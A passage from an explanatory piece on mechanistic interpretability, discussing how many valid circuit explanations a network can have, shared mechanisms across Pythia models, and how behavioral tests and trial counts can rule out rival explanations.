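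The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network, though it fell when the researchers trained one network on several tasks at once. All the networks in the full counts were tiny and had no attention, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a chat model would have. Full access to a chat model would reveal its attention weights on a given prompt, but there may be several answers to what those weights accomplish.

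Different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms, either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Every prompt had the model continue a repeated sequence, but some used common tokens and others used rare ones. The circuits for common and rare tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

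To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. The tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules. Still, the one-head and five-head models might carry out the same procedure with the work divided differently.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the model's behavior and helps people control it. An explanation that correctly predicts what happens after an edit to clause 7 may be good enough for the tenant, even if other explanations predict the same thing.

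### What behavior can exclude

A tester can learn something about a mechanism without identifying all of it. In the example with $d = 1$, suppose the tester doesn't know how many heads the model has. If every head spread its attention evenly, the output for (2, 1) would be 3.0. The model returned 3.5, so at least one head must favor one token over the other. This conclusion holds for the single head, for the heads with values of 5 and −3, and for any number of hidden pairs that cancel. It is therefore identifiable under Konda's condition, although the full list of heads is not.

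The limit on copying random strings with a fixed memory likewise excludes every mechanism whose memory is too small. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that, under standard assumptions, if two models behave identically, a reversible linear transformation and a shift will turn one model's last-layer vectors into the other's. Their earlier layers may still differ.

For a chat model, the tester can compare specific explanations that predict different replies. Suppose one explanation predicts that the model will recall a code in 90 percent of trials and a rival predicts 50 percent. If the first is true, the tester needs at least about eight trials on average to accept it with a 5 percent risk of error, according to the bound from He and colleagues. If the rival predicts 85 percent, the minimum is about 275. If both predict 90 percent, more trials of the same kind won't help, and the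 tester has to find a prompt for which the predictions differ.
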